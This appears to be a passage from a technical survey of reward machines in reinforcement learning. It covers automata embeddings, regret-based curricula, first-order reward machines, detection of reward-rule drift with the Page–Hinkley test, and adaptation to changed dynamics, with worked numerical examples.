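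ARM-FM, by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, avoids this with text descriptions of the states, as long as each new description is close to one seen in training.

A graph embedding uses the structure of the machine instead. Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, treat the machine as a graph and compute a list of numbers h(u) for every machine state u with a graph neural network. The lists start out as small random numbers. The network then updates them in several rounds:

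h(u) ← f( W₁ · h(u) + W₂ · average of [ h(u′), e(u, u′) ] )

The average runs over the states u′ that follow u, and the list e(u, u′) encodes the condition on the edge between them. W₁ and W₂ are learned weights that differ from round to round, and f normalises the result and sets negative numbers to 0. After one round, h(u) reflects the next condition, and after five it can reflect conditions up to five transitions ahead.

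In the coffee example, the third state of the edited machine leads to success on "office", as the second state of the original does. The two states therefore get nearly the same numbers, and a policy trained on the original task can walk to the office in the edited task. The effect is similar to copying Q-functions between equivalent states, but it needs no explicit comparison and comes with no guarantee.

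The network that computes the embeddings can also be pretrained separately, on automata alone. *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024), by Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, generates training examples by starting with simple "reach this, avoid that" tasks and randomly redirecting transitions. Any path through an automaton is a series of such tasks, so the examples prepare the network for other automata too. *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that agents can learn optimal policies for many tasks from embeddings that stay frozen after this pretraining.

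### Generating tasks and levels together

A policy that takes a reward machine as input must be trained on many machines, and training on random problems can be almost useless. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues train agents in Minigrid, a simulator of rooms with keys, balls, coloured squares and doors. Each training problem pairs a task, written as a reward machine, with a level, or layout. A typical task is "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Tasks draw on 889 propositions, so a random task usually includes something the level lacks, and only 2.7 percent of random pairs have a solution.

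Their method, ATLAS, selects pairs by regret, the gap between the best possible return and the return of the current policy. Since the best possible return is unknown, the agent substitutes the highest return it has achieved on that problem:

estimated regret = average over the episode of ( best return so far − estimated value )

A completed task pays 1, so typical cases might look like this:

| Problem | Best return so far | Average estimated value | Estimated regret |
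|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mastered | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Solved now and then | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

High regret thus identifies problems the agent can solve but has not mastered. A solvable problem the agent has never solved also scores close to 0, so it stays out of the curriculum until an attempt succeeds.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared four training schemes:

- **Domain randomization** trains on every random pair. It is the baseline.
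- **PLR⊥** keeps a buffer of up to 50,000 high-regret pairs and trains only on those. Half the time it tries out new random pairs, without training on them, to see whether they belong in the buffer.
- **ACCEL** also makes 7 to 10 random edits to pairs it has just replayed, and stores the results that have high regret. An edit may move an object, add a room, replace a proposition, or add or remove a machine state.
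- **ACCEL-0** works like ACCEL but generates only the simplest pairs, with one room, one object and a one-step task. All complexity has to come from edits.

When the agent stops midway through a task, ACCEL can also turn the unfinished episode into a new problem. One edit sets the machine state the agent reached as the new goal, and another starts a new problem from that point. These edits were rare and made little difference.

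Each scheme was run five times, and each agent trained for about 4.2 billion steps on tasks with one to five stages. The baseline solved almost none of 10,000 solvable test problems, while the three regret-based schemes did far better. These three reached similar final scores on 150 hand-designed problems, though the ACCEL variants reached them faster. The buffers began with simple level-task pairs and later filled with larger levels and longer tasks, and the share of solvable pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

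Most of the gap disappeared when the generator used only objects present in the level, so that 83.4 percent of pairs had a solution. The baseline then solved about 91.6 percent of the hand-designed problems, as many as the other schemes, which improved by only 1 to 3 percent. The curriculum therefore helps mainly by filtering out impossible pairs. In earlier studies of policies conditioned on logic or automata, every level contained every proposition, which may be why random training worked there.

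ACCEL needed many varied edits to perform well. Its performance fell by about 40 percent when it made one edit at a time and by about 15 percent when it made three. It also did significantly worse when it edited only tasks or only levels.

The researchers also tested the graph embedding, using PLR⊥. A policy that received only the index of the machine state did substantially worse, as the coffee example would suggest. More surprisingly, a network with one round of updates did nearly as well as one with five. The policy had apparently learned to consider only the next condition, although its input described later ones. Considering only the next condition matters when an early choice can make a later stage impossible, such as unlocking a door that has to stay locked. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) addresses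 later subgoals more directly. Its policy receives a sequence of conditions from the task's automaton and uses an attention mechanism to weigh the later ones when choosing an action. The paper reports better performance than existing methods in several domains.

### Conditions on all objects of a kind

Some changes affect the number of objects but not the general task. Suppose an agent has to visit all yellow checkpoints, in any order, and then go to a goal. An ordinary reward machine needs a separate state for every subset of checkpoints the agent may have visited. Adding a checkpoint makes the old machine wrong, and the new one has to be twice as large.

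Ardon, Parac and colleagues (2025), in *FORM*, replace the propositions on the edges with first-order logic, which can refer to objects by their properties. An edge can carry the condition "all yellow" (∀X. yellow(X)) or "some blue" (∃X. blue(X)). The same first-order reward machine then works for any number of checkpoints:

| Yellow checkpoints | Working states, ordinary machine | Working states, first-order machine |
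|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 2 |
| 6 | 64 | 2 |

An agent seldom sees all the yellow checkpoints in one step, so a buffer stores every observation until the machine changes state. The condition "all yellow" becomes true once every yellow checkpoint appears in the buffer, and "some blue" becomes true if the latest observation contains a blue checkpoint.

With two yellow checkpoints, 0 and 1, and a blue one, 4, an episode might go like this:

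| Checkpoint or goal reached | Buffer before any reset | Machine state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| yellow 0 | 0 | u₀ |
| blue 4 | 0, 4 | u₀ |
| yellow 1 | 0, 4, 1 | u₁ |
| goal | goal | accepting |

The buffer now holds the record of visits instead of the machine, but the policy still needs that information. Ardon and colleagues therefore give the policy one extra yes-or-no input for each yellow checkpoint. With six checkpoints, these inputs can take 64 combinations, as many as the ordinary machine had states. But the new machine is easier to infer, and fewer separate policies are needed.

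To infer the machine, the agent uses the same kind of logic-program search as ISA, extended with "all" and "some". It begins with a machine that has no edges, acts at random until it first reaches the goal, and then relearns from counterexamples. The search also requires that no two edges from a state to different states can apply at once, which keeps the machine deterministic. These are the times for the search that found the correct machine:

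| Task | Ordinary machine | First-order machine |
|---|---|---|
| All yellow, then the goal | 16.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Any green except checkpoint 12, then the goal, never lava | 0.6 s | 0.5 s |
| Some blue, all yellow, checkpoint 7, then the goal | no result within an hour | 12.8 s |

First-order logic helps little in the second task, where both machines have the same number of states. All the tests used a small grid with at most a few checkpoints of each colour, and 12 runs per method.

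Ardon and colleagues train one policy per machine state with PPO, and only the policy for the current state acts. At the end, all policies that acted share the reward equally, so in the first task each of the two gets 0.5. In QRM, the target for one state includes the next state's Q-values. The PPO policies depend less on each other, and a designer can replace one without retraining the rest.

In the transfer test, agents reused the machine and policies from the task with two yellow checkpoints on tasks with four and six. The machine needed no changes. The agents kept the policy for going to the goal unchanged and trained the policy for visiting the checkpoints further, starting from its old weights. In both cases, they reached an optimal policy much sooner than agents that started from scratch. Part of this advantage comes from reusing the machine, since the other agents had to infer theirs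 first.

The gain also depended on knowing which policy to retrain. When the researchers retrained both policies from their old weights, learning was still clearly faster with four checkpoints but only marginally faster with six. A single policy for the whole machine never succeeded in the new environment. The quantified condition thus made the machine transferable, but the agent still had to practise visiting more checkpoints.

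"All yellow" also covers only the objects on the agent's list. If a seventh checkpoint is missing from the list, the machine moves on after six.

### Where generalisation stops

**Unseen propositions.** In LSRM, a formula that contains a new event and cannot be split into learned parts starts with random Q-values. ATLAS can encode propositions in two ways. The simpler encoding gives each proposition its own learned numbers, so a new proposition would start with untrained values. The other builds each proposition's code from parts, such as "next to", "key", "purple" and "locked door". It performed better and can in principle represent a new combination of familiar parts, but not a new colour. The experiments test neither case because training drew on all 889 propositions. First-order machines can handle another yellow checkpoint, but a task about a new property needs a new condition. All these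 methods also need a detector for any new event.

Task length alone may not severely limit how well policies handle new tasks. The pretrained networks of Yalcinkaya and colleagues handled tasks of up to ten symbols with a success rate above 90 percent, even though their update rounds did not reach the end of such a task. Branching seems harder. When Furelos-Blanco and colleagues trained PLR⊥ on machines with up to two routes to success instead of a single sequence, its solve rate on the hand-designed problems fell by about 35 percent, although the number of machine states had not increased.

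**Different layouts.** LSRM's Q-values belong to particular cells, so a new map can make them wrong. In the FORM experiments, the goal was always in the bottom right corner, and the policy for reaching it has not had to cope with a goal elsewhere. ATLAS agents do train on many layouts, and most of the 150 hand-designed problems use the same arrangements of one, two, four or six rooms as the training levels. Only six depart from them. Within familiar arrangements, the results still vary widely, as these average solve rates show:

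| Hand-designed problem | PLR⊥ | ACCEL | ACCEL-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One room, "swap red green" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two rooms, "never unlock" | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Six rooms, "unlock doors" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Six rooms, "find" | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Six rooms, "ball offer" | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The agents unlocked doors across six rooms almost perfectly, so size does not explain the failures. A designer who uses such a policy with an edited reward machine would therefore have to test the policy on that specific task and layout, even if both resemble the training problems.

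The timing of the edit also matters, because each ATLAS episode uses one machine from start to finish and the policy's recurrent network carries information from earlier steps. If someone replaced the machine halfway through an episode, the network would still carry information from the old task, which never happened in training.

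## When the reward rule changes during training

The agents in the previous section are given a new formula, machine or map whenever their task changes. Suppose instead that an agent isn't told about the change. Delivering coffee has earned it a reward of 1 for a thousand episodes, but from the next episode on, only delivering mail earns that reward. The agent still has its old candidate machine, the traces that support that machine and the policy it trained on it.

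*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls a change in the reward rule real drift. In its example, a robot earns rewards for touching certain objects, and real drift occurs when touching one of those objects starts to bring a punishment instead. If a new kind of object appears but everything the robot knows about the old ones remains true, the guide calls the change virtual drift.

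### Two traces that no machine can fit

After the change, an exact learner such as JIRP holds these two traces:

| Recorded | Labels | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | coffee, empty, empty, office | 0, 0, 0, 1 |
| After the change | coffee, empty, empty, office | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

No deterministic machine of any size can fit both traces, because it would be in the same state each time the office label arrives. Sensor noise can also produce such a pair, but then both traces still come from the rule the agent is trying to learn.

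Tolerance for noisy rewards does not solve the problem. With a tolerance of ε = 0.5, the SRMI algorithm from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* could cover the rewards from before and after the change with an output of 0.5, but that output also fits the reward of 0 for arriving without coffee. The smallest machine then has one state and outputs 0.5 for every visit to the office, with or without coffee.

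### An invented condition

An outright contradiction at least shows the agent that something is wrong. If the new traces differ from the old ones in some irrelevant event, a machine can fit them all. Suppose the agent's first delivery after the change happens to take it across mark A:

| Recorded | Labels | Reward at the office |
|---|---|---|
| Before | empty, office | 0 |
| Before | empty, empty, office | 0 |
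| Before | coffee, empty, empty, office | 1 |
| After | coffee, some empty labels, A, some empty labels, office | 0 |

A two-state machine reproduces all four traces. Coffee moves it from u₀ to u₁, A moves it back to u₀, and the office gives a reward only in u₁, as if the agent spilled its coffee at A. Apart from transitions that no trace uses, this is the only two-state machine that fits. It is as small as the correct old machine, so a preference for small machines does not rule it out.

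The agent now avoids A. Suppose it bumps into a wall once on its next delivery, so that the labels are coffee, three times empty, office, and the reward is again 0. No two-state machine fits any more, but a three-state machine does. It gives a reward only if the number of empty labels since the coffee is even. The agent has now inferred two conditions that were never part of the task.

The contradiction appears only when the agent repeats an old label sequence exactly. That may take a few episodes in a small grid with a fixed start, but it can take far longer if the agent sometimes slips or starts from random cells. Deleting empty labels, as Prob-IRM does, helps because every plain delivery then produces the same sequence, "coffee, office".

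### How long old traces outvote new ones

A learner can tolerate contradictions by following the majority of the traces that share a label sequence. Prob-IRM's finite penalties have roughly this effect, although it also weights the classes of traces. If the agent has stored 1,000 rewarded coffee deliveries, it needs 1,001 unrewarded ones to change the majority. At four steps per delivery, that is about 4,000 wasted steps. An agent with 100,000 old deliveries would need 100,001 new ones, so the agent takes longer to replace a rule that has held for longer.

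A window limits the delay by keeping only the most recent traces. If the window holds 200 traces, nearly all of them coffee deliveries, 101 new traces are a majority no matter how long the old rule lasted. An exact learner has to wait until all 200 traces are new, because no machine can fit both the new deliveries and even one old delivery.

The window also discards traces that are still correct. A trained agent seldom breaks a decoration, for example. If a branch of the task occurs in a share p of episodes, a window of W traces contains no example of it with probability (1 − p)^W. For p = 1 percent:

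| Window | New traces needed for a majority | Chance that the rare branch is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 26 | 61 percent |
| 200 | 101 | 13 percent |
| 1,000 | 501 | 0.004 percent |

When the last episode with a broken decoration drops out of the window, the smallest machine that fits the remaining episodes has no rule about decorations. The agent may then take a shortcut across one and have to relearn the rule from the failed episode.

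Seven literature searches in December 2026 found no experiment that changes the target machine during training without telling the agent. Zheng and colleagues give the agent each new task as a formula, and Parac and colleagues vary the sensor noise but keep the task the same. The evidence on windows therefore comes from agents without reward machines.

Denker and Gepperth (2025), in *Reward-Incremental Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated robot with a camera on five tasks in a row, each lasting 5,000 steps. In the first task the robot had to approach a red cube without touching it, and in the third it had to push a cube that looked exactly the same. The robot learned with a deep Q-network and replayed past steps from a buffer, which works as a window. At the end of the third task, its average rewards were:

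| Steps in the buffer | New rule, push (best about 18) | Old rule, do not touch (best about 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.1 | −1.4 |
| 5,000 | 17.3 | −1.2 |
| 15,000 | 12.9 | 3.0 |
| 50,000 | 8.7 | 8.9 |

The two smaller buffers contained only steps from the third task by then, and the robot followed the new rule almost perfectly. The larger ones still contained steps from the first task, and with the largest, the robot kept following the old rule. Each figure averages only three runs. The experimenters also raised the robot's exploration rate at the start of each task, an advantage it would not have if the rule changed unannounced.

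Denker and Gepperth also propose a method that does not need a large buffer and report that it forgets less. But the rewards they list for it are identical to those for the three smaller buffers, so their table does not support this claim.

### When one fixed machine is enough

The agent does not need to forget anything if a label signals the switch. Suppose a lamp is green when mail orders count and off when coffee orders count, and a detector reports "green" at every step while the lamp is on. The old deliveries end with the label "office" and the new ones with "office, green", so they no longer contradict each other. A single machine with four working states (nothing, coffee, mail, both) fits all the traces. At the office, it gives a reward for mail if the lamp is green and for coffee otherwise. The target machine stays the same throughout training, so JIRP's convergence proof applies.

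A bell that rings once at each switch is harder to use. The machine has to store which orders count, which doubles the working states to eight. It also has to keep this information between episodes, whereas a standard reward machine returns to u₀ at the start of each one. If the designer left the lamp or the bell out of the list of propositions, the machine cannot detect the switch, even when the agent's camera records it.

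Adding states to the machine can also account for some changes that look like a change of rule. *Learning Optimal Behavior in Environments with Non-stationary Observations* (Boone and Rens, 2022) uses a version of the cookie task described earlier. The cookie appears in a red or a blue room, and the agent has separate actions for looking and eating. Looking into the blue room sometimes yields "cookie in blue" and sometimes "blue is empty", and Boone and Rens call such observations non-stationary.

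The rewards seem inconsistent as well. When the agent eats a cookie in the blue room, it receives the label "blue is empty" and a reward of 1. When it merely looks into the empty room, it receives the same label and a reward of 0. A machine with four states explains both:

| Machine state | Reward for "blue is empty" |
|---|---|
| Button not pressed | 0 |
| Button pressed, cookie in an unknown room | 0, and the cookie must be in the red room |
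| Cookie in the blue room | 1 |
| Cookie in the red room | 0 |

To learn this machine, Boone and Rens extended ARM, the L*-based method of Rens and colleagues. Some of ARM's queries are impossible here, such as finding a cookie before anyone has pressed the button. The extended version inserts the missing button press and keeps planning until the cookie appears in the room the query requires. Boone and Rens report that it learned the four-state machine and the original ARM could not, but they give no running times or numbers of trials. They hand-wrote the repair of impossible queries for this domain, so a new domain would need its own.

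The task stays the same throughout this experiment. The agent's earlier actions in the episode explain every difference in reward, and a machine state can record them. If cookies stopped giving a reward after the thousandth episode, the same actions would produce the same labels as before but different rewards. Adding a fifth state would not help, because nothing within an episode would show whether it came before or after the change.

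### Detecting a hidden switch

An agent that cannot observe the switch can still watch for its effects. One way to do this is the Page–Hinkley test, which checks for a lasting shift in the average of a series of numbers. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces the test to industrial quality control, where E. S. Page proposed the underlying method in 1954 and D. V. Hinkley studied it further in 1971. Hartland, Baskiotis and colleagues later used it in *Change Point Detection and Meta-Bandits for Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* to help a website-optimisation program react to abrupt changes in its rewards.

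Let x(t) be the t-th number and x̄(t) the average of the first t. To detect a rise, the test adds up the deviations from the average:

m(T) = Σ [ x(t) − x̄(t) − δ ], for t from 1 to T

It raises an alarm when

m(T) − min m(t) > λ

where the minimum runs over all t up to T. The tolerance δ makes the sum drift downwards as long as nothing changes. As *NOMAD* (2025) explains, a smaller threshold λ detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. To detect a fall, the test uses x̄(t) − x(t) − δ instead. *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) runs both sums side by side, with an optional factor that discounts older evidence.

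For a reward machine learner, a natural choice for x(t) is 1 if the candidate machine mispredicts episode t and 0 if it does not. Suppose the candidate is right for 100 episodes and then wrong every time, with δ = 0.1 and λ = 3:

| Episode | x | Average so far | m | m minus its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −10.00 | 0 |
| 101 | 1 | 0.010 | −9.11 | 0.89 |
| 102 | 1 | 0.020 | −8.23 | 1.77 |
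| 103 | 1 | 0.029 | −7.36 | 2.64 |
| 104 | 1 | 0.038 | −6.50 | 3.50, alarm |

A single sensor error would also add 0.89, but about nine correct episodes would cancel it. After 1,000 correct episodes instead of 100, the alarm still comes at the fourth error, because the test measures how far the sum has risen since its most recent low point. In the earlier example, Prob-IRM's average needed 150 surprising episodes in a row.

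The pattern of errors within an episode is also informative. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the rewards of an episode as a vector with one entry per time step. It shows that a test using the correlations between these entries is asymptotically more powerful than a threshold on the average reward. In a reward machine, an error that always occurs at the office, after correct predictions at every earlier step, suggests which edge is wrong.

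### After the alarm

The test also estimates when the change happened. In the table, the sum is lowest at episode 100, so the new rule probably began with episode 101, and the agent can discard all earlier data. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) uses the minimum in this way for a program that predicts interference. Page–Hinkley could place the change only to within a block of 100 samples, compared with 15 for the paper's own detector. Because Page–Hinkley's estimate was less precise, some old samples were mixed with the new data when the program discarded its history. The two detectors gave nearly the same results when the program kept and reorganised its history instead, and the paper concludes that the response to an alarm matters more than the choice of detector.

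An exact reward machine learner is especially sensitive to the cutoff date for discarding old traces. If it keeps even one coffee delivery from before the change, it may again find no machine that fits. A cutoff slightly too late is therefore safer than one too early, even though it discards a few valid traces.

But after the cut the agent has only four traces, all of coffee deliveries that earned no reward, and the smallest machine that fits them has one state and always outputs 0. That machine contains no information about mail or decorations, so the agent has to explore again before it can infer a useful one. If old rules tend to return, the agent could store discarded machines and first check whether one of them predicts the recent traces, without searching for a new machine.

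*DAL* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2025) attaches a change detector to any learning algorithm for stationary bandits, which are problems with repeated choices and no environment state. In experiments, the combination consistently outperformed the best existing methods. JIRP could take the place of the bandit algorithm, but gathering evidence would take longer, because the agent in OfficeWorld has to walk the whole route to find out whether mail now earns a reward, while a bandit algorithm can try any choice at any time.

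### MORPHIN: detection without a reward machine

De la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo (2026), in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces*, combine the Page–Hinkley test with ordinary Q-learning. Their agent, MORPHIN, applies the test to the total reward of each episode. After an alarm, it resets its exploration rate to the maximum and lets it decay again. It never erases its Q-table. Instead, it learns faster from large surprises, using the learning rate

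α* = α + (α_max − α) / (1 + e^−(|error| − k))

where "error" is the gap between the target and the stored Q-value. With k = 5, an error of 0 leaves the rate close to its base value of 0.1, and an error of 100 raises it to the maximum.

The main test used a 9 × 9 grid in which a goal worth 100 jumped between opposite corners every 300 episodes. De la Rosa and colleagues ran each agent 1,000 times:

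| | MORPHIN | Standard Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to converge, first change | 136 | 256 |
| Second change | 175 | did not converge |
| Third change | 168 | did not converge |
| Total steps in 1,500 episodes | 23,292 | 40,684 |

The standard agent is a weak baseline because its exploration rate decays once and never recovers, so it hardly looks for a goal that has moved. The experiment does not test MORPHIN's parts separately or compare MORPHIN with an agent that resumes exploring on a fixed schedule, so it does not show how much the detector contributes.

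In a second test, with simulated traffic lights, MORPHIN detected an increase in traffic at episode 3,000 and recovered quickly. It missed a decrease at episode 8,000 because the new rewards lay within the range it had already seen. A reward machine learner can miss a change in a similar way. Suppose mail deliveries start to earn a reward and coffee deliveries still do. The learner can discover this only if the agent sometimes delivers mail. If the agent always delivers coffee, it keeps receiving a reward of 1 and its candidate machine keeps predicting correctly, so no test on either series can detect the change.

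The settings do not carry over to the coffee task either. De la Rosa and colleagues used δ = 0.5 and λ = 300, which suit a goal worth 100 because about four failed episodes trigger an alarm. In the coffee task, if the reward drops from 1 to 0 after 300 successful episodes, the sum rises only about 58 above its minimum. It starts to fall once the running average drops below 0.5, so the alarm never goes off. The learning rate would also barely change, since an error of 1 raises it by less than 2 percent of the available range.

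A reward machine learner could reuse MORPHIN's renewed exploration almost unchanged, but it would also need a rule for discarding traces and a way to search for the new machine. Its change detector would work better with prediction errors than with total rewards, which can fall even when the reward rule hasn't changed, for example when a corridor is blocked.

### Rules that keep switching

Some rules switch back and forth. Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, consider an environment with a finite number of hidden modes, each with its own rewards and dynamics. The mode can change at every step, with probabilities that depend only on the current mode. They prove that tabular Q-learning converges even if the agent ignores the modes altogether. It converges to the optimal Q-values of an averaged environment, whose reward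 is

r(s, a) = Σ π(e) · r_e(s, a)

Here r_e is the reward function in mode e, and π(e) is the long-run share of time the environment spends in that mode. If coffee deliveries earn reward 70 percent of the time and mail deliveries 30 percent, a coffee delivery earns 0.7 on average and a mail delivery 0.3. When the distances are equal, the agent learns to always deliver coffee.

The result has several conditions:

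- The environment can get from every mode to every other, and it does not run through the modes in a fixed cycle.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often in each mode, while following a fixed policy.
- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

A rule that changes permanently violates the first condition, because the old mode never returns. The learning rates that the theorem requires also make an agent slow to adapt. A rate of 1/n on the n-th visit meets the theorem's requirement and turns each Q-value into a plain average. After 1,000 rewards of 1 for stepping into the office with coffee, it takes 1,001 rewards of 0 to bring the value below one half, as in the majority vote. With a constant rate of 0.1, seven rewards of 0 are enough, but the values never settle completely. Amiri and Magnússon simulated a radio link with four hidden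 channel conditions and evaluated a fixed policy with a constant rate of 0.01. The estimates ended up close to the predicted values but did not reach them.

The published proof also has a gap. It assumes that the next state and the next mode are independent given the current state. This is true if all modes share the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards, so the averaging argument is sound when only the reward rule changes. But if each mode has its own dynamics and tends to last, the next mode provides information about the current mode, and therefore about the next state.

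An agent can often do much better than averaging. Suppose coffee is rewarded for 70 deliveries in a row, then mail for 30, and the cycle repeats. An agent that always delivers coffee earns 0.70 per delivery. An agent that has stored both reward machines and switches after four failures loses eight deliveries in every hundred and earns 0.92. Amiri and Magnússon prove that, in the worst case, a method that uses only states and actions, and not rewards, can identify the hidden mode no better than by guessing. In the coffee task, however, the reward from a single delivery reveals the mode. Averaging is the best policy only if the mode changes so fast that the last reward doesn't help predict the next one.

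To use the theorem, an agent would need a reward machine whose states serve every mode. The four states "nothing", "coffee", "mail" and "both" would work, because labels cause the same transitions between them whichever orders count, and only the rewards change. The machine would also have to output the true average rewards. SRMI's standard version outputs midpoints, so it would give 0.5 for coffee and 0.5 for mail. Its variant for asymmetric noise averages the rewards, so it would give 0.7 for coffee and 0.3 for mail. But neither version would find the four states from mixed traces, because with a tolerance of 0.5 both would select the one-state machine that gives a reward for every visit to the office.

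## When the dynamics, objects or event detectors change

Suppose coffee deliveries still earn the same reward, but someone has built a wall, changed a lock or bumped the coffee sensor. The target machine hasn't changed, so correctly labelled traces from before the change still show which label sequences earn a reward. The agent should keep these traces, which it should discard only when the reward rule changes. It has to repair its policy, its labelling function or a machine it inferred when the old environment kept it from observing part of the rule.

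### A new wall and an old policy

When a new wall blocks a route, the agent can keep a reward machine supplied by a designer, along with the labelling function and the shaping potentials. But the Q-values may be wrong in every machine state, because the agent may need that route at any stage of the task.

Q-learning gives up an old route slowly. Suppose the agent carries coffee and stands at (4, 5), just above the office, and a wall now blocks the move down. The stored value of that move is 1. Walking into the wall earns 0 and leaves the agent where it was, so with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5 the update is

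q((4, 5), u₁, down) ← 1 + 0.5 · [ 0 + 0.9 · 1 − 1 ] = 0.95

The update target includes the outdated value of the move that failed. If there is a three-step detour around the wall, its stored value is 0.81, and the agent walks into the wall five times before it prefers the detour. With QRM or CRM, each collision also corrects the values for the other machine states.

A model of the dynamics can speed this up. Balloch, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, present WorldCloner, an agent without a reward machine that stores rules such as "with the yellow key, unlocking opens the door". Two failed predictions in a row tell it that something has changed. It can then correct a rule after a single observation, and it trains its policy on a mixture of 60 percent real and 40 percent simulated experience. The tests used small grid worlds, with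 three runs per change. Adaptation time is the number of real steps the agent needed to reach 95 percent of its final performance:

| Change | WorldCloner | PPO, no world model | DreamerV2, neural world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 980,000 | 2,250,000 | 530,000 |
| Lava becomes harmless and opens a shortcut | 83,000 | 139,000 | Never found the shortcut |
| Lava becomes deadly and closes a shortcut | 1,070,000 | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 |

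In the two cases where DreamerV2 adapted, it needed more than 200 times as many policy updates as WorldCloner. Even WorldCloner and PPO took more than 25,000 steps to react to the shortcut, which was hard to notice because the old route still worked.

Whether making lava harmless counts as a change of dynamics depends on the reward machine's propositions. Balloch and colleagues treat the task as fixed. That holds if the proposition leading to the rejecting state is "agent destroyed", because the machine is still correct and the event no longer occurs on lava. If the proposition is "lava", the target machine has changed and someone has to remove that edge.

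The new lock raises a similar problem for machines that reward intermediate steps. Suppose a designer wrote the DoorKey machine with the event "has yellow key", and the door now needs the blue one. An agent that takes the blue key, opens the door and reaches the goal never leaves u₀, so it gets no reward. To earn the machine's rewards, it must also fetch the yellow key, which no longer opens anything. The task has always been to reach the goal, but the designer built a fact about the old lock into the machine. A machine that specifies only the task is less likely to fail when the dynamics change than one that also specifies how to do it.

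### A condition the old map hid

An inferred machine can depend on the old map even if nobody intended it to. Suppose the only door to the office is behind the coffee machine, so that every walk to the office passes the coffee. The true rule requires coffee and then the office, but the agent never sees an office visit without coffee. The smallest machine that fits its traces has one state and pays 1 for every office label. Then someone opens a second door:

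| Map | Labels | True reward at the office | Reward from the one-state machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One door | coffee, empty, empty, office | 1 | 1 |
| One door | empty, empty, empty | office not reached | office not reached |
| Two doors | empty, office | 0 | 1 |

This error is overgeneralisation from dependent events. It was harmless on the old map because the shortest route to the office was also the best way to deliver coffee, but on the new map the agent takes the second door and reaches the office without coffee.

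If the environment still supplies the rewards, JIRP recovers well. The new trace is a counterexample, and fitting both it and the stored coffee delivery requires a second machine state. These are the same two traces as in the earlier inference example, so the solver may first return the machine that counts empty labels, and the agent then needs another counterexample. The agent can keep all its old traces because the target machine fits the traces from both maps. For the same reason, the convergence argument of Xu and colleagues applies again from the moment the door opens, as long as the agent keeps exploring and its episodes are long enough for the new map.

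Prob-IRM's finite penalties are also less of an obstacle here than after a change of rule. The correct machine fits both the old deliveries and the new failures, so the new traces have to outweigh only the machine's extra length, not a thousand old deliveries as well.

The error is more serious if nobody supplies rewards any more and the agent relies on its inferred machine. The agent then walks through the second door, credits itself with a reward of 1, and never receives the counterexample that would correct the machine.

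### Examples of what should not earn a reward

A designer can guard against this with negative examples, which are label sequences known to earn no reward. For the coffee task, the example "office, reward 0" rules out the one-state machine before the second door exists. The agent cannot produce this example by walking on the old map, so it has to come from a person who knows the rule or from a simulator where the designer can remove walls.

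One way to find useful examples is to take a successful trace, drop the empty labels and delete one event at a time. For "coffee, office", this gives "office" and "coffee", and a person says whether each would still earn the reward. A task with five events needs five questions, while checking every shorter nonempty subsequence takes 30.

Deleting events tests only which ones are necessary. To uncover prohibitions, such as a ban on decorations in a building that had none, the designer would have to insert events. With eight propositions and three positions in "coffee, office", there are up to 24 ways to insert a single event, and the number grows with the vocabulary and the length of the task. No example can cover an event that nobody has thought of.

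Prob-IRM already generates examples by running subsequences of a machine's edge conditions through that machine. If the agent has the correct reward machine for the coffee task, it generates "office" as an incomplete trace. This example helps keep the coffee condition in the machine even if the agent later moves to a building where every route passes the coffee. If the agent starts with the overgeneralised machine, whose only path to success is "office", it generates "office" as a goal trace, which adds evidence for the mistake.

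### From a failed plan to a reward machine

A change can leave the agent with no known way to finish the task. A planning robot has a list of operators, each with preconditions that must hold before an action and effects that hold after it. To put a can in a bin, it might plan to pick up the can, reach the bin and place the can, with a separate policy for each step. If someone puts a locked door in front of the bin, the "reach the bin" step fails, and the robot may have no operator for opening doors.

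Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, have the robot build a reward machine to help it learn the missing skill. This machine doesn't define the task, which is still to put the can in the bin. It encodes a guess about how to get there, and the robot revises it during training:

1. The robot starts a provisional list of operators. It keeps its existing names for objects and properties, and notes where the failed operator did not work.
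2. It acts and watches for changes in those properties. From each change it forms an operator whose effects are the properties that changed, whose preconditions are those that held beforehand, and whose cost is the number of steps taken. If two operators have the same effects, it merges them and drops preconditions that are inconsistent.
3. It generalises across objects. After picking up an apple, it assumes that it could also pick up an orange.
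4. It makes a plan with the provisional operators and turns the planned states into a reward machine, which pays for each planned transition.
5. It trains a policy. A step that completes a planned transition earns the machine's reward. Any other step earns a curiosity reward, equal to the squared error of a neural network that predicts the next state.
6. When the policy succeeds often enough, the robot stores it as a new operator and returns to its original plan.

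Suppose the light is off and the robot plans to turn it on, pick up the can and place it. The machine then has four states, one before the first step and one after each step. Writing F for "at some point" and X for "from the next step on", the published formula for this plan is

F light ∧ X F picked ∧ X F (placed ∧ ¬picked)

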